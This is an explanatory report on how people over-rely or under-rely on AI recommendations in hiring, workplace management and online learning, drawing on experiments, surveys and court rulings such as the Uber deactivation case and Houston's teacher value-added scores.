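# Over-reliance on AI recommendations in hiring, workplace decisions and online learning

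## What is over-reliance on a model's recommendation, and how is it measured?

Over-reliance on AI means accepting a model's output when it is wrong and the person accepting it could have found the error. The problem arises wherever an organisation has a model propose something and a person approve it. An employer may have software rank 300 applicants and ask a recruiter to confirm the top 20. A course provider may have a model mark essays and ask a tutor to look over the marks. Counting on a person to catch the model's mistakes in this way is usually called human oversight, and the law often requires it.

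A recommendation here is any output a model gives someone who has to make a decision, such as a score, ranking, shortlist, summary, grade or answer. The reviewer is the person whose job is to check the recommendation before it takes effect. A reviewer overrides a recommendation by deciding against it.

### Where models make recommendations

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States and catalogued the hiring software that came up. They divide hiring into five stages. A manager defines the job, and recruiters look for candidates by advertising or approaching people directly. Recruiters then screen the applications and interview those who pass, and a manager makes someone an offer. The researchers found AI features at every stage except the offer. Models write job descriptions, search candidate databases, filter applicants,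 draft interview questions and summarise interviews. Database search was the most common function, and it predates ChatGPT. AI may still influence the offer, because the manager may be working from a shortlist and summaries that models produced.

For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM, the American association for human-resources (HR) staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. Of these, 39% worked in organisations whose HR departments used AI, and 27% reported AI in recruiting, more than in any other HR activity. Among the largest organisations, the share using AI in HR was 60%. According to SHRM, the main recruiting uses are writing job postings, screening and matching résumés, and scheduling interviews; of these, only screening involves a judgement about a person.

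Figures for managing staff are much higher, largely because the definition is wider. It includes software that only collects data about workers, and many of the tools counted contain no AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers about 15 uses of software, from allocating shifts to sanctioning poor work. In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Tools that evaluate workers were rarer outside the United States, at 35% of firms in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. Desmarais (2025), reporting for Euronews, cites a study for the European Commission with a narrower definition, in which a quarter of Europe's workplaces used algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers used to make.

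There are few figures on AI use in online courses. SHRM's survey puts AI use in learning and development at 17%, but that covers employers' own training, where models generate quizzes and suggest what an employee should study next. It leaves out universities and commercial course platforms. Course providers also use models to grade work and answer questions. When a model answers a question, the person checking the answer is usually the learner, who does not yet know the subject.

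### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated outputs and discount evidence against them. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, and the research began in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses that research's distinction between commission and omission errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a recruiter rejects a qualified nurse because the screening tool gave her a low score. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a recruiter passes an applicant with a forged certificate. The standard measures of over-reliance count commission errors, which are easier to count because there is a record of the wrong output but not of a missing warning.

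The broadest recent assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review shaped with help from over 100 independent experts. The report concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. In one randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. The report gives two explanations for such behaviour: people overlook signs of an error, or they believe the system's judgement is better than their own. It also discusses deskilling, which is the loss of an ability, or the failure to gain it, because a system does the task. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided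 was about 6% lower some months after AI support was introduced.

The size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Researchers have little access to data on real use and few long-term studies. The discussion of automation bias covers aviation, monitoring tasks, medicine, data annotation and writing with a chatbot, but not hiring, so applying the general finding to recruiters requires some extrapolation.

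People also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, when they reject automated advice that is better than their own judgement. The tendency to do this is called algorithm aversion. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, found more under-reliance than over-reliance. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer had been correct. They were misled in more than 10% of such cases when the AI systems agreed with each other on a wrong answer.

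### Why agreement proves little

The easiest measure to calculate is the agreement rate, which is how often the reviewer's final decision matches the recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported it. On its own, the agreement rate cannot distinguish a reviewer who follows the system from one who reaches the same answer independently. For example, two judges who are each right on 95% of yes/no questions, and whose errors are unrelated, will agree on about 90% of cases without seeing each other's answers.

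Suppose a system makes yes/no recommendations on 100 applications and is right on 80. The reviewer accepts all 80 right outputs and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Three different rates describe this same performance:

- Agreement is 95%, because the reviewer accepted 95 of 100 outputs.
- Acceptance of wrong outputs is 75%, or 15 out of 20.
- Final accuracy is 85%: the 80 right outputs plus the five wrong ones that the reviewer overrode.

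An employer who sees only the 95% overall acceptance rate might suspect rubber-stamping, or might equally well conclude that the system is excellent. The 75% acceptance rate for wrong outputs is alarming if the reviewer was there to catch errors. Yet the final accuracy of 85% beats the system's own 80%, and it may also beat what the reviewer would have managed alone. Overriding can introduce errors too: if the reviewer had also rejected five correct outputs, accuracy would have dropped back to 80%, no better than using the system without a reviewer.

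Agreement also falls only slightly when the system is much worse. If the same reviewer, with the same habits, used a system that was right on only 60 cases, agreement would fall from 95% to 90%, while accuracy would fall from 85% to 70%.

The rate at which people accept wrong outputs is more informative, and in experiments it can be high. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They accepted the wrong advice or failed to correct it about six times in ten. This rate doesn't show whether the advice caused the errors, because some of those participants would have got the answer wrong anyway.

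### Counting the judgements that people abandon

A stricter measure deals with that objection. It takes the cases in which the reviewer's own first judgement was right and the system's output was wrong, and asks in what share of them the reviewer gave up the right answer. To calculate it for the 100 applications, one has to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the output. Here is one possibility, consistent with all the figures above:

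| First judgement | System's output | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |

This reviewer gets 72 cases right alone, so the system's help raises accuracy by 13 points. The reviewer started with the right answer in 12 of the 20 cases where the system was wrong, and abandoned it in seven of them. The strict measure is therefore 7 out of 12, or 58%. It excludes the other eight cases, in which the reviewer and the system made the same mistake from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that, in general, nobody can infer reliance when a person's first judgement already matches the advice.

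The strict measure can vary even when the acceptance rate stays at 75%. If the reviewer had started with the right answer on only five of the 20 cases and kept it every time, the strict measure would be zero. If the reviewer had started with the right answer on all 20, the strict measure would be 75%.

Researchers disagree about whether to count those eight shared mistakes as over-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, about ten follow an older convention that counts them, and ten follow a newer, stricter one that leaves them out. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring how much harm the advice causes. But the review still failed to catch these mistakes, which will matter to a wrongly rejected applicant and should matter to an employer who pays for the review as a safeguard. The stricter convention also leaves out cases that the reviewer got wrong at first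 glance but would have got right by checking properly. And on a yes/no question a pure guess is right half the time, so some of the correct judgements that people abandon were only lucky guesses.

Nine of the same 22 experiments report relative self-reliance, the complement of the strict measure. It is the share of right first judgements that people keep after wrong advice, here 5 out of 12. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested advice from large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots), pairs it with the share of wrong first judgements that people correct after right advice. In the table, that share is 20 out of 20. Dividing this 100% by the strict measure's 58% gives a ratio of about 1.7. A ratio above 1 means that people take right advice more readily than wrong advice, which is some evidence that they can tell the two apart.

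A rate of over-reliance depends on its denominator. The seven abandoned judgements in the table are 58% of the cases where a right first judgement met a wrong output. They are 22% of the 32 cases where reviewer and system first disagreed, which is the denominator in Raees and Papangelis's definition. They are 10% of all right first judgements, the denominator that *AI, Take the Wheel* used for its 1.7%, and 7% of all cases. A low published rate may therefore mean that people were vigilant or only that the system was seldom wrong.

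Outputs on a scale need another tool. If a manager would rate an employee at 60, sees a system's rating of 80 and settles on 70, the manager has moved half of the way. Researchers call this fraction the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Reliance can be measured as the fraction of the way a person moves towards the advice, where 0 means the advice had no effect and 1 means the person adopted it fully. People move about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, according to earlier work that Rosbach and colleagues cite, though family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI moved 54%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) classes both this fraction and the rate at which people switch to the system's answer as descriptions of how people rely on AI. Judging whether they were wise to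 rely on it is harder, because that also requires knowing whether the advice was good.

### What a study has to record

The strict measure requires a known right answer for every case and a record of what the reviewer would have decided unaided. In the usual two-step design, participants judge a case, then judge it again after seeing the system's output. About 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used some version of this design.

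Alternatively, the same people can judge the same cases twice, once without AI and once with it. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved performance overall, but it also led the experts to replace accurate estimates with inaccurate ones at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found similar rates, from 6% to 11%.

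If a study did not record people's judgements before they saw the AI's advice, researchers can use a control group instead. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who saw the advice with others who judged the same cases without it. For example, if 40% of the unaided group reach a different answer from the AI's wrong recommendation, but only 16% of the advised group do, the advice has reduced disagreement by 24 percentage points out of a possible 40, an acceptance rate of 60%. This method gives a rate for the group, but does not show which individuals changed their answers because of the advice.

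Rates measured in the laboratory probably do not apply directly to an office. In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. The two-step design also makes people form a judgement before they see the advice. A recruiter who opens a list that software has already ranked has no first judgement to change. The company's records may show only the ranking and the final choice, so researchers have had to run controlled experiments on recruiters to learn more.

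## Do people who screen job applicants follow biased or wrong recommendations?

In some experiments, people who screen applicants follow a biased system's recommendations almost completely, while in others the recommendations barely affect their choices. The studies differ in who took part and what was at stake, but the biggest difference may be how much other information participants had when choosing.

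### A biased system and equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran what they describe as the largest experiment so far on how people make decisions with racially biased AI. They had usable data from 528 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played a recruiter and had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The time limit was meant to imitate the pace of real screening. Some participants chose candidates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, and others for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper or usher.

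Two of the candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Names and résumé lines, such as a post in a Black student union, signalled race. The researchers had other people rate the work histories beforehand and used the four closest in quality for each occupation. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the system never recommended him.

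The system was a simulation. Participants first chose without advice, then made three more choices with advice, in random order. Neutral advice recommended one White candidate and one non-White candidate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured White candidates at the rate three real language models had in a separate test, or favoured non-White candidates at that same rate.

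Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate had to pick three of the remaining four, which meant two from one group and one from the other. The table shows the researchers' estimate of the probability that White candidates would get the majority, alongside the share of recommendations that favoured them.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: participants |
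|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | .493 | – | .414 |
| Neutral | .500 | .488 | .500 | .537 |
| Moderately pro-White | .737 | .750 | .765 | .704 |
| Severely pro-White | 1.000 | .904 | 1.000 | .848 |
| Moderately anti-White | .263 | .250 | .235 | .227 |
| Severely anti-White | .000 | .093 | .000 | .138 |

For high-status jobs, participants who received no advice were about equally likely to favour either group. Advice severely biased towards White candidates raised the probability of a White majority to .904, and advice severely biased against them lowered it to .093. When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices were about as biased as the advice. Of the 16 comparisons between biased advice and either neutral advice or none, 13 were statistically significant.

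These estimates come from 1,526 of the original 2,300 trials. The researchers discarded 345 trials (15%) in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, which they treated as lapses of attention. They discarded another 429 because an error had distorted the recommendations in some early trials.

Biased recommendations still influenced participants who had a low opinion of them. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the system was severely biased against White candidates. Those who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severely biased advice matched the stereotype by recommending White men for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones. Their choices changed by 49.3% when such advice went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people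 resist bias they recognise. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their ratings after screening, so some may have rated the system poorly because they had just disagreed with it.

Adding participants' hiring experience or familiarity with AI in hiring did not improve the fit of the researchers' statistical model. This is weak evidence about professional recruiters, because few participants resembled them. When asked about their experience, participants most often answered that they had hired or managed people a little (39%).

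Some participants took an implicit association test before screening. This timed sorting task, which employers use in unconscious bias training, measures how readily someone links racial groups with high or low status. Taking the test first seemed to raise the selection of candidates who defied the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

### What following the advice cost

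Following the advice in this experiment could not lead to a worse hire, because the four real candidates were about equally good. Participants had to leave one of them out, and the résumés gave them little reason to choose which one. It was therefore sensible for anyone who thought the recommendations were probably informative to follow them. Each participant also saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, and it could be a coincidence that two White men were recommended for one job.

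Every man the system recommended could do the job, so the experiment does not measure over-reliance in the sense of accepting a wrong answer. The system was biased because it repeatedly favored men in close calls, and the people checking its recommendations did very little to correct this. Employers should still worry about the result, because close calls are probably common when hundreds of people apply, and a tool that always settles them the same way will deprive one group of interviews.

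Recruiters are also supposed to notice when a system recommends someone unsuitable. A series of five German experiments tested this with 1,403 students and HR employees. Participants screened 16 two-page résumés for a job as head of quality management at a car company. They checked each résumé against a list of criteria, so their decisions could be marked right or wrong. Half of the applicants met the criteria. Some participants also saw the result of a supposed prescreening, which was right about three-quarters of the time.

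Both students in the first experiment and HR employees in the second, who averaged about three years' experience in the field, often failed to dismiss wrong advice, and this lowered their performance. In each experiment, participants without advice judged about 68% of the résumés correctly. Accepting every recommendation would have raised that to 75%, because three-quarters of the résumés came with right advice. Yet participants with advice did not do significantly better than those without, because the gains from right advice and the losses from wrong advice roughly cancelled out.

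On average, participants rated wrong advice lower than right advice, so they must have caught some of the errors. But students who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as the right advice they followed, so they seem not to have noticed anything wrong with it. Participants had only 45 seconds per résumé in the first two experiments, though the researchers chose that limit because real recruiters spend less than a minute.

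The other three experiments tested whether explanations would help. Some participants saw heatmaps, which highlight the passages that most influenced a system's prediction, and others saw charts. Neither made people less likely to follow wrong advice, which matches the earlier result from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. One possible reason is that a heatmap draws attention to the highlighted passages, while the evidence against the prediction may be in a passage that isn't highlighted.

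The experimenters also varied the supposed source of the advice. Students did slightly better when they believed a human had done the prescreening, but this difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for participants' attitudes and experience. HR employees treated the two sources alike. In contrast, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (2022) that recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI, according to a summary in Kaya and Bogers's *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). Traits such as extraversion and self-confidence also affected how far recruiters accepted the AI's advice. The two studies' results are compatible, because people can trust a source less and still follow it just as often.

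### Professionals who mostly went their own way

The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a much larger test on professionals. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. About 95% of them managed staff, so the results apply more to managers than to junior screeners.

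The applicants came from a group of 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to pay back. The HR professionals chose whom to hire for the adding task, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair, knowing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The researchers paid HR participants according to how many sums one of their hires had completed, and bankers according to how much one of their borrowers had repaid.

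A group of 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" system that used both. Each system gave every applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic it considered. The generic system graded men well above women and Germans somewhat above Italians. It was also more accurate than the fair system. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

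Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, the largest gap possible, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, an abstract for a conference talk on the experiment, reports that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, but in the full report that figure applies only to the strongest recommendations.

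Participants choosing at random between two applicants would pick the recommended one half the time. A rate of 55% is equivalent to following the advice on one pair in ten and choosing at random on the other nine. Even this may overstate the system's influence, because applicants with good grades also have qualities that participants might have liked anyway. But when the researchers held the applicants' characteristics constant, a better grade still made participants more likely to choose someone.

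HR professionals deciding without AI hired people who had completed 59.1 sums on average, which was no better than choosing at random. With either system, the average was 59.9. If those using AI had accepted every recommendation, it would have been 64.8 with the generic system and 61.2 with the fair one. These participants lost more by ignoring good recommendations than by following bad ones. However, at the rates the researchers paid, following the generic system throughout would have added only about 84 cents to average earnings of around €6. The researchers had also trained the systems on the same people the systems were grading, which gave them an advantage they would not have with new applicants.

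Participants were paid for performance, so they stood to earn more by following the discriminatory system, which was more accurate because it used gender and nationality. Someone who rejected its advice out of fairness was doing what human oversight is meant to do, even though it cost them money. But participants rejected the fair system's advice just as often, so fairness cannot be the main reason they ignored the discriminatory system.

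### One experiment, several summaries

The Joint Research Centre's accounts of this experiment can seem to contradict each other. EU Policy Lab, the unit that ran the study, reported in *Fair decision-making* (2024) that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one, and that oversight might perpetuate discrimination. The peer-reviewed paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, makes both points, concluding that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias and reporting that the generic system pulled their choices towards discrimination.

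Both findings can be true, because one describes individual choices and the other describes group averages. Suppose participants choose the woman in 52 of every 100 choices between a woman and a man. If a system that recommends men switches five of those choices from the woman to the man, participants now choose the woman 47 times. They ignored the system nearly all the time, but their slight preference for women still became a slight preference for men.

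Without AI, participants slightly favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. According to the paper, participants who used the generic system favoured men over women instead, and Italians did worse. With the fair system, the gender gap disappeared, but German participants still preferred German applicants, although the system ignored nationality.

The nationality result is firmer than the gender result. When the researchers examined the grades for single characteristics, the nationality grades clearly pushed choices towards Germans, while the gender grades had only a marginal effect. The full report also gives two accounts of the gender result. According to its executive summary, the generic system introduced a bias against women, but according to its detailed results, both systems reduced an existing bias against men. Choices moved towards men in both accounts, but the accounts differ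 on how far.

### Do reviewers accept the advice they already agree with?

According to the conference abstract, decision-makers also tended to endorse suggestions that matched their own discriminatory preferences. If so, reviewers would be worst at catching the biases they share with the system.

The evidence that people trust AI advice more when it matches their own preferences is weaker than it sounds. Before participants made their choices, Gaudeul and colleagues asked them which kinds of applicant they preferred. Those preferences predicted whom they chose about as strongly without AI as with either system. A person who prefers German applicants will agree more often with a system that also prefers them, even if its grades have no influence. To support the claim, the study would need to show that the grades influenced people who share the system's bias more than others. There are hints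 of this for gender, since the generic system shifted men's choices towards male applicants more than it shifted women's. The report is inconsistent about nationality: the system influenced Italians more according to one passage and Germans more according to another.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave 260 people recommendations biased towards German or Turkish candidates. According to Wilson and colleagues, participants relied on the system less once they noticed its bias. This fits the American experiment, in which people who called the advice unimportant resisted the familiar stereotype but not its reverse.

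It is harder to reconcile with the Joint Research Centre's result, because those participants were told plainly that the generic system might lead them to discriminate. They still rated it as fair as the other system and followed it as often. Perhaps a general warning at the start has less effect than noticing the system make a mistake about a particular applicant.

There was also no significant relation between how much participants said they had relied on the AI and how often they followed its recommendations. Asking reviewers is therefore not a good way to find out whether they think for themselves.

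The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge company guidelines. They thought they were better than a system at judging individual cases and soft qualities, such as interview performance. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had been correct, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

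### Recruiters doing their real jobs

Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters on the job at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, the recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact an average of about 23 people. Since 2023, a system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months, and recruiters looked at the recommendations for 37,070 of them.

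The measure was a parity ratio, which is the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted divided by the share of men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to be contacted, and a lower ratio means that women were less likely. If Jobindex had contacted the system's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. It was 0.813 for recruiters who didn't look at the list and 0.854 for those who did.

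Recruiters did not simply accept the ranking. The ratio was 0.791 among the recommended candidates they contacted, compared with 0.710 at the top of the system's list for the same vacancies. It was 0.876 among the people they found by searching afterwards. Among recommended candidates, balance was lowest for those whose summaries recruiters only saw, higher for those whose CVs they opened, and highest for those they contacted.

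It is unclear how they achieved this, because Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender in its search results, which makes it difficult to balance a list on purpose. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the system may have learned its bias from earlier years, when recruiters could still see names and photographs. The recruiters may have applied better criteria than the system.

The benefit of combining the two is less certain than the correction. Recruiters chose when to look at the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 may reflect the kinds of vacancy they used it for. The ratio compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, qualified or not, so many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if recruiters treated every applicant fairly. The study shows that recruiters made a biased list less biased, but it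 does not record which recommendations were wrong, so it cannot show how often recruiters accepted a bad candidate or missed a good one.

### Why the results differ

The two large experiments used different measures, but their results still conflict when put on the same scale. In the American study, the severe advice moved the probability of a White majority from .493 to .904, about 81% of the distance to full compliance. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the strongest advice moved choices from 50% to 55%, or 10% of the distance.

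The most likely explanation is that participants differed in how much they could base a decision on besides the advice. The American participants faced four nearly equal candidates, and the advice was the easiest way to separate them. The European professionals saw six facts about each applicant and had just stated which of these mattered to them, so they had their own criteria for comparing each pair. Those criteria did not help predict who could add quickly, but they gave the professionals grounds to disagree with the system. In the German experiments, the list of requirements was enough to decide every case, and the difficulty was finding the evidence in time.

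Being a professional seems to explain less. HR employees in the German series followed wrong advice much as students did. But the Joint Research Centre's task gave professionals little chance to use what they know, because recruiters have no special knowledge of how income or age relates to skill at adding up numbers. Only the Jobindex recruiters were doing work they had practised, with their own search tools, and only they visibly corrected the system.

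The experimenters also prepared participants differently. The American team concealed the purpose of the study, while the Joint Research Centre warned users of the generic system about discrimination. That warning probably doesn't explain the low rate of following, because participants who used the fair system received an assurance instead and didn't accept more of the advice. The form of the advice may also have mattered. Reviewers may simply accept or reject a single recommendation, whereas a grade for each characteristic shows them exactly where they disagree. However, the German experiments found no benefit from explanations, which counts against this idea.

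The stakes also varied, and higher stakes did not reliably lead to better judgement. The American participants received the same $8.65 whatever they chose. The European professionals could earn more by choosing well, which may have encouraged them to rely on their own judgement, but they still did no better than chance. At Jobindex the vacancies were real, and recruiters could see how the candidates they contacted responded.

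Those recruiters could also ignore the list, and did so for 37% of vacancies, so their success is weaker evidence about firms where recruiters have to start from the system's ranking. The quality of the system may matter as well, since an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua with 181 recruiters suggests that better AI can lead people to put in less effort. None of these studies varied how much the candidates differed while keeping the recruiters and the system the same, which would directly test whether people follow advice mainly when they have little else to base a decision on.

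## What happens when a system advises on managing or dismissing staff?

A manager usually knows far more about a current employee than a recruiter knows about an applicant. If people follow recommendations mainly when they have little other information, managers should find it easier to disagree with a system about their own staff. This holds only if the manager has seen the employee's work and is free to act on what they saw. A large employer may send the system's output to someone in another country who has never met the employee.

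A system that rates staff may draw on records of their working time, speed, location or phone calls, whereas job applicants choose what to put in a résumé. Employees also usually face worse consequences than rejected applicants, because they can lose pay or a job they already depend on rather than miss an opportunity.

### How common these tools are, and what managers think of them

OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports the full results of the six-country survey of managers described earlier. More than three-quarters of American managers said that their firms provided at least ten of the 15 kinds of tool the survey covered. Across the six countries, 14% of firms provided tools for punishing poor work and 23% provided tools for rewarding good work. These figures don't measure how often a manager penalises someone because the software suggested it.

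Sixty per cent of managers who used such tools said their decisions had improved. The OECD attributes this to better information, faster decisions and greater autonomy. But the managers were judging their own decisions, and in the Joint Research Centre's experiment people's accounts of how much they relied on AI did not match their behaviour. American managers commonly believed that the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

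Nearly two-thirds of users had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't follow the system's logic. A manager who can't follow the logic may notice that a low rating conflicts with months of good work, but can't tell whether the system made a mistake or detected a real problem that the manager missed.

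Nearly 90% of managers said their firms had some safeguard, most often guidelines on using the tools. The OECD says more research is needed on how well these safeguards work.

### Following the system, or following a stereotype

Three experiments in the Netherlands tested what people do when a prediction about an employee conflicts with other evidence. Participants had to make a decision about teachers' contracts, given a prediction of how a teacher would perform and information that contradicted it. Some believed that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

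The comparison separates deference to a machine from deference to advice in general. If people followed the algorithm more often than the expert when both made the same prediction, that would be evidence of automation bias. There was no such evidence in the first experiment, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904.

This result shows only that people did not trust advice more when it came from an algorithm. They could still have trusted both sources too much.

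The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it does not. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

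Selective adherence, where managers follow a system's advice more often for one group than another, can produce discrimination even when the system has none. Suppose a system wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 minority teachers and 100 majority teachers, and the evidence in their favour is equally strong. If managers end the contracts of 60 of the minority teachers and 40 of the majority teachers, they follow the system half the time overall, which looks like independent judgement, but the minority teachers are 50% more likely to lose their contracts because of an error. An audit of the system would not detect this discrimination, because it comes from the managers' decisions.

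The Dutch study is better evidence than the Joint Research Centre's that reviewers endorse advice matching their own prejudices, because the researchers changed the teacher's background while keeping the prediction the same. However, the participants were making hypothetical decisions about teachers they didn't know.

A third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. It again found no sign of automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. The researchers ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in other ways, such as training, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

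### The risk team that reviewed Uber drivers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three linked judgments on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. The court had to decide whether people at Uber had really reviewed the software's findings before ending drivers' access to work. This mattered because European data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to information about them.

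Uber had told the drivers it was deactivating their accounts for fraud. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023), a summary of the ruling, records that the drivers lost significant income and that nobody at Uber contacted them personally or heard their side.

Uber said that people had made the final decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary on the case, sets out the procedure as the company described it. Software called ERAF first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then took the final step, following internal protocols that required them to analyse other facts and circumstances, besides the software's information, to confirm fraud or rule it out.

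The procedure requires two people to look beyond the software's output and allows them to clear the driver, but the court found nothing to show that the Kraków team had done "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator, there were no examples or figures of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers, reports that the court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, overturning the lower court on this point.

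*Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a note by the EU agency Eurofound, likewise reports that the court rejected Uber's argument about human review. WageIndicator's summary describes the same reasoning but ends with the inconsistent statement that every case involved meaningful human intervention, which is closer to the lower court's view.

The ruling doesn't establish how often the risk team accepted a false accusation, or whether these drivers had committed fraud. Uber's lack of evidence that its reviewers had made any difference counted against it. A written protocol couldn't supply that evidence because it shows only what reviewers were supposed to do. Records of drivers whom the team had contacted and then cleared would have been much more persuasive.

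Hearing the driver's account can also make the decision more accurate. If software mistakes a run of cancelled trips for fraud, a reviewer who looks at the same trip records may well make the same mistake. The driver might be able to explain that a faulty phone kept cancelling the trips.

In the Ola case, drivers in the United Kingdom asked for information including their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and how the company allocated journeys. WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers* (2023) explains that the court ordered Ola to provide enough information for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. The finding about symbolic review comes from the Uber case.

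The court also ordered Uber to give drivers the personal data behind the deactivations so they could check its accuracy, and rejected trade secrets as grounds for a complete refusal. Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023, a lower court held that the company owed €584,000 in penalties over its handling of two drivers' dismissals, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023).

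These rights did not depend on whether the drivers were employees, which is a separate dispute. In January 2026, the same appeal court declined to treat all Dutch Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026).

### Houston's teacher scores

Uber's reviewers could have phoned a driver to check, but the school district in Houston, Texas, used scores that neither the teachers nor their managers could check. The scores came from a statistical model that predates today's AI, but the same problem would arise with any system whose owner keeps its workings secret.

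From the 2011–12 school year, the district rated teachers partly on how much their students' test results improved. It used a system called EVAAS, made by the software company SAS, which compared the average improvement of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), describes how SAS turned the result into an index:

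teacher gain index = value-added score / standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the score is. Suppose two teachers' students both fall 3 points short of the state average. If the standard error is 1 for one teacher and 2 for the other, their indices are −3 and −1.5. The district would have rated the first teacher "well below" average and the second only "below". A manager who reads the index as a measure of how bad a teacher is will misunderstand it, because it measures how strong the statistical evidence of a shortfall is.

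The cutoff between those two ratings was −2. An expert for the teachers pointed out that there is no meaningful difference between scores of −2.01 and −1.99, yet they fell into different categories. If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone will put about 2.3% of teachers whose true effect is exactly average below −2 in any given year.

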